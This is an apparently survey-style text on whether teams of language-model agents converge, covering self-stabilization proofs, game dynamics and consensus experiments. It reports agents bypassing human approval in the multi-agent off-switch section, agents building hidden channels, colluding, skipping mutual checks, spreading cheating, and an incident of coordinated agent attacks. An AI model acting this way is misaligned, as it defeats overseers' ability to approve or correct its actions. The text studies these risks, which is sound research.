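Real agents rarely all act at the same time. In *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing*, Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues (2015) let a scheduler decide which agents act at each step, provided that the schedule is fair, meaning that every agent acts infinitely often. They assumed that each agent's rule is deterministic, uses only a limited number of recent steps, and ignores the agent's own actions. Always playing the best reply to the others' actions is such a rule if there is only ever one best reply. They proved that if such a system has two or more stable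 states, some fair schedule keeps it from ever converging.

In the proof, a history is called committed if every fair schedule from it leads to the same stable state. Suppose every starting state were committed. If two starting states differ only in one agent's action and that agent acts first, it makes the same choice in both cases because it ignores its own action, and the two runs are identical from then on. Both starts must therefore lead to the same stable state. Any starting state can be turned into any other by changing one agent's action at a time, so every start would lead to the same stable state. But there are at least two stable states, so some start must be uncommitted.

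A similar argument shows that from any uncommitted history, the scheduler can eventually give any chosen agent a turn and still leave the outcome open. By repeating this for each agent in turn, the scheduler lets every agent act infinitely often while the outcome is never decided. The argument resembles Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's proof that machines cannot be sure of reaching agreement if one of them may fail, but here no agent fails and no message gets lost.

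Internet routing is the main practical case. The internet consists of many smaller networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to choose routes for their traffic. Suppose networks A and B each have a direct link to some destination, but each prefers to send its traffic through the other. There are two stable outcomes, one in which A goes through B and one in which B goes through A. If both start with the direct link and update together, each switches to the route through the other. Traffic would then loop between them, so both return to the direct link, and the cycle repeats. Sami, Schapira and Zohar had already proved that if a network has more than one stable set of routes, the protocol may never settle. Jaggard and colleagues derived this from their general theorem, along with similar results for electronic circuits, congestion control and the spread of technologies among friends.

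The theorem no longer holds if agents may take their own actions into account. For example, suppose agent A always keeps its current channel and agent B copies A. The pair still has two stable states, but it converges under every fair schedule. As in Dijkstra's ring, it helps if one participant follows a different rule. The theorem also does not apply to the random rule for the two channels, because an agent's decision to stay depends on its own channel, and the scheduler cannot control the random choices.

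Limiting how long an agent may wait can also help a group converge. *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics* (Jaggard, Schapira and Wright, 2011) describes n agents that each choose x if all the others are on x, and otherwise choose y. If just one agent is on y, the scheduler can run that agent together with the next one, which moves the y one place along. By repeating this, the scheduler can keep the y travelling round the group forever, like the privilege in Dijkstra's ring. This schedule lets each agent act at least once in every n−1 steps. If every agent must act more often than that, the group always converges.

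Random starting states are less reliable. In another of their examples, ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 possible starting states, of which at most 42 can lead to a stable state.

Jaggard and colleagues proved that it is hard in general to check in advance whether a given group of agents always converges. For n agents with two actions each, the check can require communication that grows like 2ⁿ. Even if a compact circuit describes each agent's rule, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. A designer who wants a guarantee therefore has to build the group so that convergence can be proved.

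### Rules that never settle

So far, an equilibrium has meant one fixed action per player. If players can also choose their actions at random, every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium. When A wants to share a channel and B wants to be alone, the equilibrium is for both players to pick each of the two channels with probability one half. But players who adjust their probabilities in response to one another may never reach it.

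Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) that no uncoupled dynamics are guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even when there is only one. Their players adjust gradually and deterministically to the current state of play, and "uncoupled" means that a player's adjustment doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. A player therefore adjusts in the same way in every game where its own payoffs are the same, even if the other players' payoffs move the equilibrium. The search rules with two or three rounds of memory are also uncoupled, but this result doesn't apply to them because they use memory and, in one case, random choices.

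*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), by Jason Milionis and colleagues, proves that in some games the long-run behaviour of any dynamics must differ from the set of Nash equilibria, or even from the set of approximate ones. The result also covers players who know one another's payoffs. A rule can still reach an equilibrium from every start, although the result is sometimes taken to rule this out. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) mentions a trivial rule that does so in every game by choosing one equilibrium in advance and going straight to it. Such a rule ignores the game's other equilibria, so its long-run behaviour does not match the full set. It also requires someone to compute an equilibrium first. Nobody knows a rule with easily computed steps that reaches an equilibrium in every game from every start, and the 2026 paper argues that the real obstacle is the difficulty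 of computing an equilibrium.

Agents that use a standard learning rule called multiplicative weights can instead swing more and more widely between actions. Each agent keeps a weight for each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how well the action would have done. The size of this factor is the step size. Suppose A wants to share a channel, B wants to be alone, and each agent triples a weight for every unit of expected payoff. If A starts with a 75% probability of choosing channel 1 and B with 50%, B begins to avoid channel 1, and A follows. After eight rounds, A's probability has fallen to 9%. It then rises again, and each swing is wider than the last.

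A smaller fixed step size slows this down but does not prevent it. Let p and q be the two agents' probabilities of choosing channel 1. The product p(1−p)q(1−q) is largest at the equilibrium, where both are one half. From any other start, the product falls in every round, so the agents keep moving away from the equilibrium. Cheung and Piliouras proved in 2019 that the same rule is chaotic in games of this kind, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Two groups that start almost identically can end up behaving quite differently, which makes any one group's behaviour hard to predict.

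### Games in which agents do settle

Convergence is much easier to prove in a potential game, where a single quantity, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. If players move one at a time and only when they gain, every move raises the potential. This cannot go on forever in a finite game, just as the number of clashes in graph colouring cannot keep falling forever, and the players can stop only at a pure Nash equilibrium.

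The two-channel game has a potential, which is 1 if the agents match and 0 if they do not. If they do not match, an agent that switches alone raises the potential to 1. If both switch at once, each expects to gain, but the potential stays at 0. The guarantee therefore depends on a scheduler that lets one agent move at a time, or on some randomness in who moves.

Randomness also helps in a much wider class of games. Suppose each player keeps its current action with some probability and otherwise switches to its best reply. With two channels and a probability of one half, this is the random rule again. According to *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), players who follow it reach a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1 in any game where, from every starting point, they could reach one through some series of best replies made by one player at a time. Most games with a pure Nash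 equilibrium have this property if they have many players with few actions each. But "most" refers to all possible games of a given size, and the tasks people give to agents are not a random sample of these.

Other positive results concern averages. An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by always playing the best single action, given what the others did. A no-regret rule makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero. Agents that swap channels forever earn nothing, but either would have matched half the time by staying on one channel. Each agent's regret is therefore one half per round, so agents that follow a no-regret rule cannot swap forever.

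If both players in a zero-sum game follow regret-based learning rules, each earns on average at least as much as it could guarantee by playing optimally. In other games, a stricter version of these rules leads to a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player could gain by replacing one of its actions with another wherever it occurs. Jaggard and colleagues point out that these results hold even if agents don't act at the same time, as long as there is a limit on how long each may wait. Regret-based learning is therefore less sensitive to the scheduler than best replies are.

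*ALIGN* (2026) applies this approach to language-model agents that propose answers to a question on behalf of a user. After any number of rounds, the agents' policies, averaged over time, form an approximate Nash equilibrium with high probability.

However, we can infer little about any particular moment from an average. In the game where A chases B, the agents' average play can be close to one half while their probabilities swing between extremes. This matters when the legitimate set is defined by a rule that must hold at all times. Suppose the rule is that exactly one of two agents holds the lock on a file. If both hold it half the time and neither holds it the other half, the average number of holders is one, but the rule is broken at every moment.

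### Theorems about teams of language-model agents

Until recently, few theorems dealt specifically with language-model agents. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a common design in which an orchestrator divides a task among several workers, and treats the workers' choices as an approximate potential game. *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) gives the general definition of such a game. When one player changes its action, the change in its payoff may differ from the change in a single potential function by at most α. A combination of actions that optimizes this function is an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than α by changing its action alone.

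Chen and colleagues use the quality of the team's whole output as the potential. It is the sum of the workers' separate scores plus a term for each pair of subtasks that affect each other. If every such term lies between −κ and κ, and no subtask affects more than d others, then α is at most 2dκ. If workers take turns and make a change only when it raises their own score by more than 2dκ, each change also improves the whole output. Since each worker has finitely many options, the team must stop at an approximate equilibrium.

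For ten workers with scores between 0 and 1, three neighbours each and κ = 0.02, no worker can gain more than α = 0.12 by changing alone. Another result puts the quality of the whole within 1.5 points of the sum of the best separate scores, which is at most 10. If κ is 0.2 instead, α is 1.2. Since scores run from 0 to 1, no worker can gain more than 1 anyway, so every possible output counts as an approximate equilibrium and the theorem does not rule any out.

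The theorem also assumes that each worker's score depends only on its own output, so the workers do not respond to one another. In effect, the result is that good separate work adds up to good joint work if the parts hardly interact. In the two-channel game, by contrast, the whole value comes from the interaction. There κ is 1, each agent has one neighbour, and α is 2, so being on different channels counts as an approximate equilibrium.

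A second group of theorems by Chen and colleagues covers agents that adapt by writing lessons into a memory they read later. Suppose each update removes, on average, at least a fraction γ of the current error, but mistaken lessons add at most ν. If the agent keeps every lesson, the theorem guarantees only that its average error will eventually be no higher than about ν/γ. With γ = 0.2 and ν = 0.05, this bound is 0.25, and in some cases the error does stay at that level.

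Having a model judge the lessons by reading them does not solve this in general. An agent could write exactly the same lessons in two environments, even though the ones that help in one do harm in the other. A judge that sees only the text has to make the same decisions in both, so it cannot reduce the error in both. A check that depends on the environment, such as running the software's tests, can tell the two environments apart. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a text-only judge accepted 34.5% of harmful lessons, while a check against the environment accepted 6.2%.

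*Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) deals directly with interacting parts of a shared solution. In each round, every agent works from the same frozen version of that solution and proposes a change to its own part. A verifier scores the proposals exactly. A coordinator then merges either proposals for parts that do not affect each other or a combination that the verifier has checked as a whole. This rule is needed because two changes that each help on their own can do harm together. Under it, the shared solution never gets worse by the verifier's measure.

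From any starting solution, the expected gap to the best one shrinks by at least a fixed fraction per round until it nears an error floor, which depends on how accurately the agents can judge the effects of their changes on other parts. The fraction is μq/κ, where κ now stands for the number of groups needed to keep interacting parts separate. μ is the size of the improvements that agents could make alone, relative to the remaining gap, and q is the share of those improvements that they find. When three language-model agents planned routes for nine robots, μ was at least 0.43, q averaged about two thirds and κ was 3. With these values, and ignoring the floor, the gap shrinks by nearly 10% per round and halves in seven rounds.

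This is close to a stabilization time for a team of language-model agents. But the verifier has to score the whole solution and the coordinator decides what goes into it, so the team is not decentralized in the sense used here. The theorem also requires that whenever the solution is not the best possible, at least one agent can improve it alone.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves a convergence result for agents without a coordinator. Each agent uses the history of play to predict what the others will do and chooses its reply accordingly. Under assumptions about how well the agents learn to predict one another, their play is close to a Nash equilibrium in every round from some point on, with probability 1. That point varies from run to run, and the theorem gives no time limit for reaching it.

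Most of these theorems assume that someone can list the agents' possible actions. This is easy when the actions are channels or robot moves, but difficult when agents negotiate in ordinary language, where a new kind of promise or threat is a new action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) identifies this as an open problem. Without a complete list, researchers may find an equilibrium among a sample of strategies that is not an equilibrium of the real interaction.

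### Why an equilibrium need not be safe

In self-stabilization, the designer chooses the set of legitimate states. In a game, the players' payoffs determine the equilibria, which may not be states the designer would accept. At an equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone, but all the players may still be worse off than they could be, or they may do well at the expense of others, as when pricing agents settle on collusion.

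Suppose two agents can each check the other's work or skip the check. If both check, each earns 4. An agent that skips earns 3 whatever the other does, and an agent that checks alone earns 0. Both checking and both skipping are equilibria. The designer wants both to check, and so would the agents if they could choose together. But an agent that thinks the other is equally likely to check or skip expects 2 from checking and 3 from skipping. This makes both skipping the risk-dominant equilibrium, and according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, agents that learn independently and with some noise select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

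An equilibrium can be bad even when all the agents share the designer's goal. Ilin and Richtárik describe two software modules whose shared interface can be improved only by changing both at once. If each agent owns one module, neither can improve anything alone, so both keep their current versions, even if they have perfect information and the coordinator checks every combination of their proposals.

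Convergence makes such states harder to leave. If an operator resets one of the two skipping agents so that it checks again, that agent earns 0 instead of 3 and soon goes back to skipping. The group has recovered from the disturbance, as a self-stabilizing system should, by returning to the state the operator was trying to correct.

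## Which assumptions of the proofs fail for learning agents

A self-stabilization proof applies to a group of agents only if they satisfy its assumptions. Seven assumptions that are easy to satisfy with a ring of small machines are hard to satisfy with language models. Few of them fail completely, and when one is roughly true, a weaker guarantee usually still holds.

### Faults leave the program intact

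A convergence proof treats the configuration after the last fault as a new starting point and shows where the program ends up from there. The proof holds only if the program has not changed. *Self-stabilizing Total-order Broadcast* (2022) therefore assumes that faults can corrupt the state in any way "while keeping the program code intact".

A fault in Dijkstra's ring could replace machine 0's special rule with the copying rule that the other machines use. If all the machines then held the same number, none could move, and the ring would permanently lose its privilege. Tixeuil classifies such a change as a code fault and notes that it usually results from an attack.

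With language models, ordinary messages can have a similar effect, because the context mixes instructions with data. A note from another agent that the task list is out of date is data, but it can change how the agent treats the list from then on. Training goes further, because it changes the model's weights. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, expects accounts of a recent attack by a group of OpenAI agents to end up in the training data of later models. Anderson doubts that one incident will have a large effect, but repeated incidents might make later models more likely to form such groups. Resetting every agent would not undo a fault in the weights.

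Recovery is still possible with the help of a source that the fault cannot reach. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such a source helps. Four agents worked in sequence on 120 arithmetic problems. The first extracted the facts, the second set up the calculation, the third carried it out and the fourth formatted the answer. The researchers planted a wrong value in the first agent's output. When each later agent saw only the previous agent's message, accuracy fell to between 23% and 67% of its fault-free level, depending on the model. When the later agents could also see the original problem, accuracy was between 69% and 96% of that level.

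Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers replaced the words of the problem with blanks, so the extra text alone did not explain it. On two of the four models, an additional agent that inspected the work changed no answers unless it could see the problem. These were small models running without extended reasoning. Stronger ones may notice more errors, but no model can recover a fact that is missing from everything it can read.

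Agents with a real task have to return to a particular goal, so some intact record of that goal must exist. Dijkstra's ring needs no such record, because any number will do as long as all the machines copy it.

### Frozen weights as a finite program

One objection is that the boundary between program and state has only moved. If nobody trains a model while it is in use, its weights are a fixed program and its context is the state. A misleading note then corrupts only the state. Since the context has a maximum length, the number of states is finite, and the theory of self-stabilization applies.

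*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) makes the first part of this precise. It shows that a language model with a limited context is equivalent to a Markov chain, which moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Each state is a possible context, made up of tokens (words or pieces of words). If the vocabulary has T tokens and the context holds at most K of them, the chain has about T^K states. At each step, the model adds one token and drops the oldest if the context is full. Zekri and colleagues prove that the chain has a single long-run distribution over contexts, whatever prompt it started from.

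This kind of convergence does not help a designer. If every token has a nonzero chance of coming next, the model can get from any full context to any other in K steps, so the only closed legitimate set contains every full context. Dijkstra set this case aside as trivial. If a developer forbids unlikely tokens or always chooses the most likely one, the chain may have smaller closed sets, but someone still has to find one and show that it contains only acceptable behaviour.

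With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500,000 possible full contexts. Nobody has exhibited a closed legitimate set in a space of this size. Zekri and colleagues show that after n steps, the chain's distance from its long-run distribution is at most (1−2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋−1), where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another in K steps. The probabilities of getting from any one context to each of the 10^500,000 possible contexts add up to 1, so ε cannot exceed 10^−500,000. The bound is therefore almost uninformative until the model has run for a comparably huge number of steps.

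Convergence can be slow even in tiny models. Zekri and colleagues trained a model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context window of three, which gives 14 states. It reached its long-run distribution in about 300 steps at the usual sampling temperature, but had not reached it after a million steps at a fifth of that temperature.

The objection is therefore correct in principle, but it does not supply a proof. A system with many states can still have a short convergence proof. Ten nodes with ten colours have ten billion configurations, but colouring can be shown to converge simply because the number of clashes keeps falling. Nobody has found a similar quantity that reliably falls as a language model processes its context.

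### The legitimate set can be written down and checked

Closure and convergence are both defined in terms of the legitimate set, so proving either requires an exact definition of that set. Nobody has such a definition for much of what people want from agents, such as good answers to hard questions.

*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles this by assuming a "quality oracle", a function, unknown to the agents, that scores every possible answer. Its protocol, Aegean, lets agents read one another's reasoning and revise their answers until enough of them agree. It guarantees an answer at least as good as the best individual answer within some majority of the agents. Suppose that two agents answer 17 and one answers 13, which is correct. The two agents who answered 17 form a majority whose best answer is 17, so the guarantee permits the wrong answer.

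The proof also assumes that an agent that reads several answers can match the best of them. Ruan and colleagues tested this by letting models exchange answers. On 100 general-knowledge questions, the accuracy of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, rose from 43% to 79%. But the model changed 64 answers for a net gain of 36, so at least 14 of the changes did not turn a wrong answer into a right one. The assumption seems to hold on average, but the proof requires more than that.

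Another approach is to define legitimacy by something that software can record. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies gray failures, in which an agent stays responsive and follows the protocol but does worse work. Its version of closure requires that a degraded agent, once isolated, stay isolated until it recovers. Software can easily check whether an agent is on the isolation list, but the system has to infer whether it belongs there from the scores that other agents give its work. If those agents misjudge the work, the list may be stable but wrong.

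A proof can therefore still cover a substitute for the designer's real goal, such as file ownership or a list of isolated agents. The proof is more useful the more closely the substitute matches that goal.

### Correct steps preserve legitimacy

Proving closure means checking that every permitted step from a legitimate configuration leads to another legitimate configuration. For the ring, this check is short because a move only passes the single privilege to the next machine. A language-model agent's steps are less predictable. The MeshHeal study notes that even a healthy agent has a nonzero probability of error, so the group can leave the legitimate set without any fault in the usual sense.

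Agents can also stop agreeing even when each one works as intended. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, two of three agents favour 17, but after the agents read each other's reasoning, two favour 13. Aegean can therefore require an answer to keep its support for several rounds before accepting it.

*Dijkstra's Self-Stabilizing Algorithm in Unsupportive Environments* (Dolev and Herman, 2001) addresses the same problem for simple machines, using a version of Dijkstra's ring in which each machine reads its neighbour's number correctly only with probability p. Closure is impossible because any read can be wrong. The paper instead requires what it calls weak stabilization, which means that the system has zero probability of staying in illegitimate configurations forever and so keeps returning to legitimate ones. This differs from Gouda's property of the same name. The paper also proposes calculating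 the share of time the system spends in legitimate configurations.

A simple formula gives this share. Let q be the chance per step that a fresh error takes a legitimate group out of the legitimate set, and let R be the mean number of steps it needs to recover. A legitimate period lasts 1/q steps on average and is followed by R steps of recovery. The long-run share of time in the legitimate set is therefore

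(1/q) / (1/q + R) = 1/(1+qR)

Dolev and Herman's smallest example has three machines, each holding 0 or 1, and a scheduler that picks one of them at random at each step. Only two of the eight configurations, (0,1,0) and (1,0,1), are illegitimate. A legitimate ring enters one of these only if the scheduler picks the machine to the right of the privileged one and that machine misreads its neighbour. If each read is correct with probability p, this happens with probability q = (1−p)/3 per step. In an illegitimate configuration all three machines are privileged and any correct read repairs the ring, so the expected repair time is R = 1/p steps. If three reads in four are correct, q is 1/12 and R is 4/3, and the ring is legitimate 90% of the time.

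For language-model agents, the guarantee that a group will stay in a legitimate state becomes at best a statement of how often it is in one. This may be acceptable for drafts that someone will check, but it is a poor guarantee for payments.

### Faults stop for long enough

In a convergence proof, the step count starts at the last fault. *Self-stabilizing Total-order Broadcast* assumes that this fault occurs before the execution begins, on the grounds that such faults are rare. Tixeuil writes that a self-stabilizing system can still be useful if intermittent faults, which may occur at any time, are rare enough.

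The formula shows how rare these errors have to be. If q = 0.001 and R = 100, the group is legitimate for 1,000 steps on average and then recovers for 100, so it is legitimate about 91% of the time. If q = 0.01, both periods last 100 steps and the share falls to 50%. Adding agents can raise q this much even if each one is equally reliable. If each agent independently has a 0.1% chance of such an error per round, q is about 0.001 for one agent and 0.01 for ten.

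The 50% figure is optimistic because the formula assumes that no new errors interrupt recovery. With q = 0.01, the chance of 100 steps without an error is only 37%. If recovery takes exactly 100 error-free steps in a row and every error forces the group to start again, the mean recovery time is ((1−q)^−100 − 1)/q, or about 173 steps, and the share of time in the legitimate set falls to (1−q)^100, or about 37%.

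| Chance of an error per step (q) | Share if errors do not interrupt recovery | Share if every error restarts recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 0.6% |

The two calculations nearly agree when the time between errors is much longer than the recovery time. When errors are more frequent, the result depends heavily on how errors during recovery affect the group.

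Deleting an agent's false statement from shared memory does not always end the fault, because other agents may have copied it into their own notes or based new records on it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, concludes that corrupt state spreads faster than any mechanism can contain it. The survey found no system that can withdraw an authorization and then trace every copy and every later record that relied on it.

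Control engineers can treat errors that never stop as a disturbance and prove that the system stays within some distance of its target, with a larger distance for larger errors. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) applies this method to systems in which a language model adjusts the settings of a conventional controller. If the controller can tolerate disturbances and the model's errors have a known bound, the combined system has a weaker guarantee of this kind. Du and Chan call this a design template rather than a theorem, because nobody has a general bound on the errors. A model can be confident when it is wrong, so its own probabilities do not show how often it errs.

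### Faults are few or independent

Fault containment and Byzantine fault tolerance need this assumption, but ordinary self-stabilization does not. Byzantine fault tolerance usually requires that fewer than a third of the participants be faulty, so a system of ten can tolerate at most three.

A system is unlikely to exceed this limit if its agents fail independently. If each of ten agents is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, four or more are wrong at the same time only about 0.1% of the time. If all ten are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, the figure is 5%, about fifty times as high. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, though copies of one model often make identical choices.

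Randomized algorithms also depend on machines making independent choices. Herman's ring of three machines keeps its surplus tokens whenever all three make the same choice. With independent coin tosses, it recovers in 4/3 steps on average. If similar machines made the same choice 90% of the time, it would take ten steps on average, and if they always did, it would never recover.

Anderson describes two ways errors could spread or coincide among agents. One agent can influence another, as happens when cheating spreads through a group. Agents can also share an environment, such as a company's code, and something in it might mislead all of them at once. Anderson does not measure how strong these correlations are, but recommends that the models monitoring agents ideally come from a different model family.

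Correlated errors also invalidate the formula 1/(1+qR). Suppose that ten copies always err together, in 0.1% of steps. With q = 0.001 and R = 100, the formula gives 91%. But the 100 steps might be the time that nine sound agents need to repair one agent's error. If all ten are wrong in the same way, none may notice. If recovery takes 10,000 steps, the share falls to 9%, and if the group never recovers, the long-run share is zero. When errors spread from agent to agent, each error also makes others more likely during recovery, so one cannot measure q and R on isolated errors and then combine them.

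Some guarantees can still hold after a burst of simultaneous errors. *Self-stabilizing Byzantine Fault-tolerant Repeated Reliable Broadcast* (2022) treats exceeding the one-third limit as another transient fault, from which the system recovers once the number of faulty participants falls below the limit again. This would help if a bad update misled every agent for an hour, but not if the agents shared a misconception that stayed in their weights.

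### Participants and channels stay fixed

Many proofs assume a particular network. For example, if enough machines join Dijkstra's ring, the range of numbers each machine can hold may be too small for the proof to apply.

MeshHeal's routing rule is a more recent example. Each agent estimates how many links separate it from the nearest agent with a certain ability. An agent with the ability sets its estimate to zero, and every other agent adds one to the smallest estimate among its neighbours. These estimates converge in finite time if the network stays fixed and updates arrive reliably. But whenever MeshHeal isolates an agent, the network loses that agent's abilities, and the estimates must converge again. If no other agent has the ability, the estimates rise forever unless the designer sets a maximum, because each agent keeps adding one to its neighbours' outdated estimates.

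Language-model agents can change the network in ways that are harder to track. They can start further agents or communicate through any file they can edit, and some have built hidden channels. This also affects snap-stabilization, because it usually requires the designer to know how many messages a channel can hold, and the designer cannot know this for a channel that the agents invented.

If changes to the network are rare, the system can recover between them. Superstabilization adds some protection during a change, but *Ideal Stabilization* (2009) points out that such protocols withstand only one change at a time. A group that constantly adds and removes agents may never have enough time between changes to recover.

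Small changes to a network can determine whether its agents ever agree. In a standard model that Du and Chan describe, each agent continuously moves its value towards those of its neighbours. How quickly the agents agree depends on the network's algebraic connectivity, a number calculated from its links. For three robots agreeing on a direction, this number is 3 if every robot is linked to both others and 1 if they form a chain. If a link in the chain breaks, the number falls to 0 and the robots may never agree.

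In some systems, a language model now chooses these links, or the weight that each agent gives to its neighbours. A proof for one network does not necessarily cover the next one the model chooses. In their survey, Du and Chan find the "heaviest LLM usage paired with the lightest degree of stability analysis" in networks of many agents. Language models already coordinate drone swarms, vehicles and traffic signals, but almost none of the surveyed work proves anything about the resulting collective behaviour. The survey, which they do not claim is exhaustive, mostly covers robotics, vehicles and communication networks, so it offers less evidence about groups of software agents.

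### Participants follow the rule and have no goal of their own

In the ring, a machine gives up its privilege when it moves, and every convergence argument relies on this. An agent that benefits from controlling a file might keep control of it, leaving all the others to wait. Even if every agent follows the rules, agents that respond strategically to one another may never settle into stable behaviour. Ruan and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that agents can fail only by not responding, and otherwise always follow the protocol. A designer could instead treat agents that break the protocol as Byzantine and try to contain them. But this works only if enough of the others follow it, and when every agent has its own goal, possibly none will.

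In AI safety, an agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even when each agent is corrigible on its own.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017) models a single agent that can act, wait for a human's permission or switch itself off. If the agent is unsure whether its action is good and the human always decides correctly, waiting has no downside and may prevent harm. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, waiting has a downside. Agrawal and colleagues build on this model, using β to measure how error-prone the human is. If β is 1, for example, the human approves an action worth 1 unit about 73% of the time. If the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it prefers to wait exactly when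 μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). With σ and β both equal to 1, these limits are −0.5 and 0.5, so an agent that expects a value above 0.5 acts without asking.

In the main example, two agents each control one of a firm's advertising campaigns under a single manager. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If one agent has scrapped its campaign, the other prefers to wait, because 0.48 is below the limit. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the result is worth 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The table shows the value each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first.

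| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

The only pure Nash equilibrium is for both agents to launch without asking. If agent 2 launches and agent 1 waits, the manager might run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. By launching too, agent 1 takes part of the budget away from campaign 2. Both agents would have higher expected payoffs if both waited (0.39 and 0.40), but agent 1 could then raise its payoff to 0.41 by launching.

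This happens because another agent's presence changes what each action contributes. If agent 2 will launch, agent 1's campaign adds 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. Agent 1 expects this contribution to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. That exceeds the limit for waiting, which is half the variance, or 0.16, so agent 1 no longer has an incentive to ask.

Corrigibility carries over to the group if the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, because whether an agent should wait then doesn't depend on what the other agent does. Agrawal and colleagues show that this holds for any number of agents. But a small departure from the sum can break it. For example, an agent that expects 0.4 from its action would wait if it were alone. If combining the two actions adds a bonus of 0.15, its expected contribution when the other agent acts is 0.55,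 which is over the limit.

Even agents that agree on the best outcome can fail to reach it. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act at once. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so a system that expects the other to act will act too, although each would get more if both waited.

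In these models, the agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, and do not learn from what the others do. Communication might help them agree either to wait or to act. The result also depends on the agents being able to override the manager's off switch. If ordinary software blocked any campaign the manager had not approved, neither agent could get ahead by launching first.

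## Experiments on whether language-model agents converge, and on what

Even without a proof that a group of language-model agents will settle, researchers can run the group and observe whether it does. They have done this with tasks ranging from picking a number to debating euthanasia. To support a claim of self-stabilization, such an experiment has to show that the group reaches a lasting outcome from different starting states, and that the designer wanted that outcome.

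### Agreeing on a number

In one of the simplest tasks, each agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group has to agree on one of these numbers. No agent has any reason to prefer one number over another. In each round, every agent sends all the others a number and a short justification, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. If no agents are faulty, ordinary software could solve this in one round by having every agent choose the lowest number.

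In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) ran the game 600 times without faulty agents, using groups of 4, 8 or 16 copies of a small open model, either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B. The groups reached a valid agreement in 41.6% of runs overall, 67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with Qwen3-8B. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the instructions did not mention malicious agents, but in 59.1% when they warned that there might be some.

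Most failures were of liveness, meaning the groups ran out of time before agreeing. When Berdoz and colleagues added Byzantine agents, agreement became less likely, but the groups still rarely stopped on an invalid result.

Giving agents more rounds does not necessarily help them agree. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) had 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B play a similar game for 10, 20 or 30 rounds, with ten runs per setting. With six Byzantine agents added, the honest agents never agreed, even with 30 rounds. A suitable program could have guaranteed agreement, because fewer than a third of the 21 agents were Byzantine. When ordinary software discarded the highest and lowest numbers before the honest agents saw the rest, they agreed in almost every run. The Byzantine agents pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes, so a subtler attacker might still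 succeed.

### Colours, pairs and leaders

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on five standard distributed-computing problems. The agents formed networks of 4, 8 or 16, and each could exchange messages only with its neighbours. They had four to six rounds for the three local tasks and 2D+1 rounds for consensus and leader election. D is the network's diameter, the largest number of links on the shortest path between any two agents. A run counted as solved only if the agents' final answers together formed a valid solution.

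| Task | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus: all choose the same value, 0 or 1 | 69% | 100% | 99% |
| Leader election: exactly one agent says it is the leader | 19% | 96% | 89% |
| Matching: agents pair up until no two unpaired neighbours remain | 18% | 55% | 75% |
| Colouring: no two neighbours choose the same group | 14% | 58% | 62% |
| Vertex cover: coordinators reach every link, and none is superfluous | 8% | 40% | 73% |

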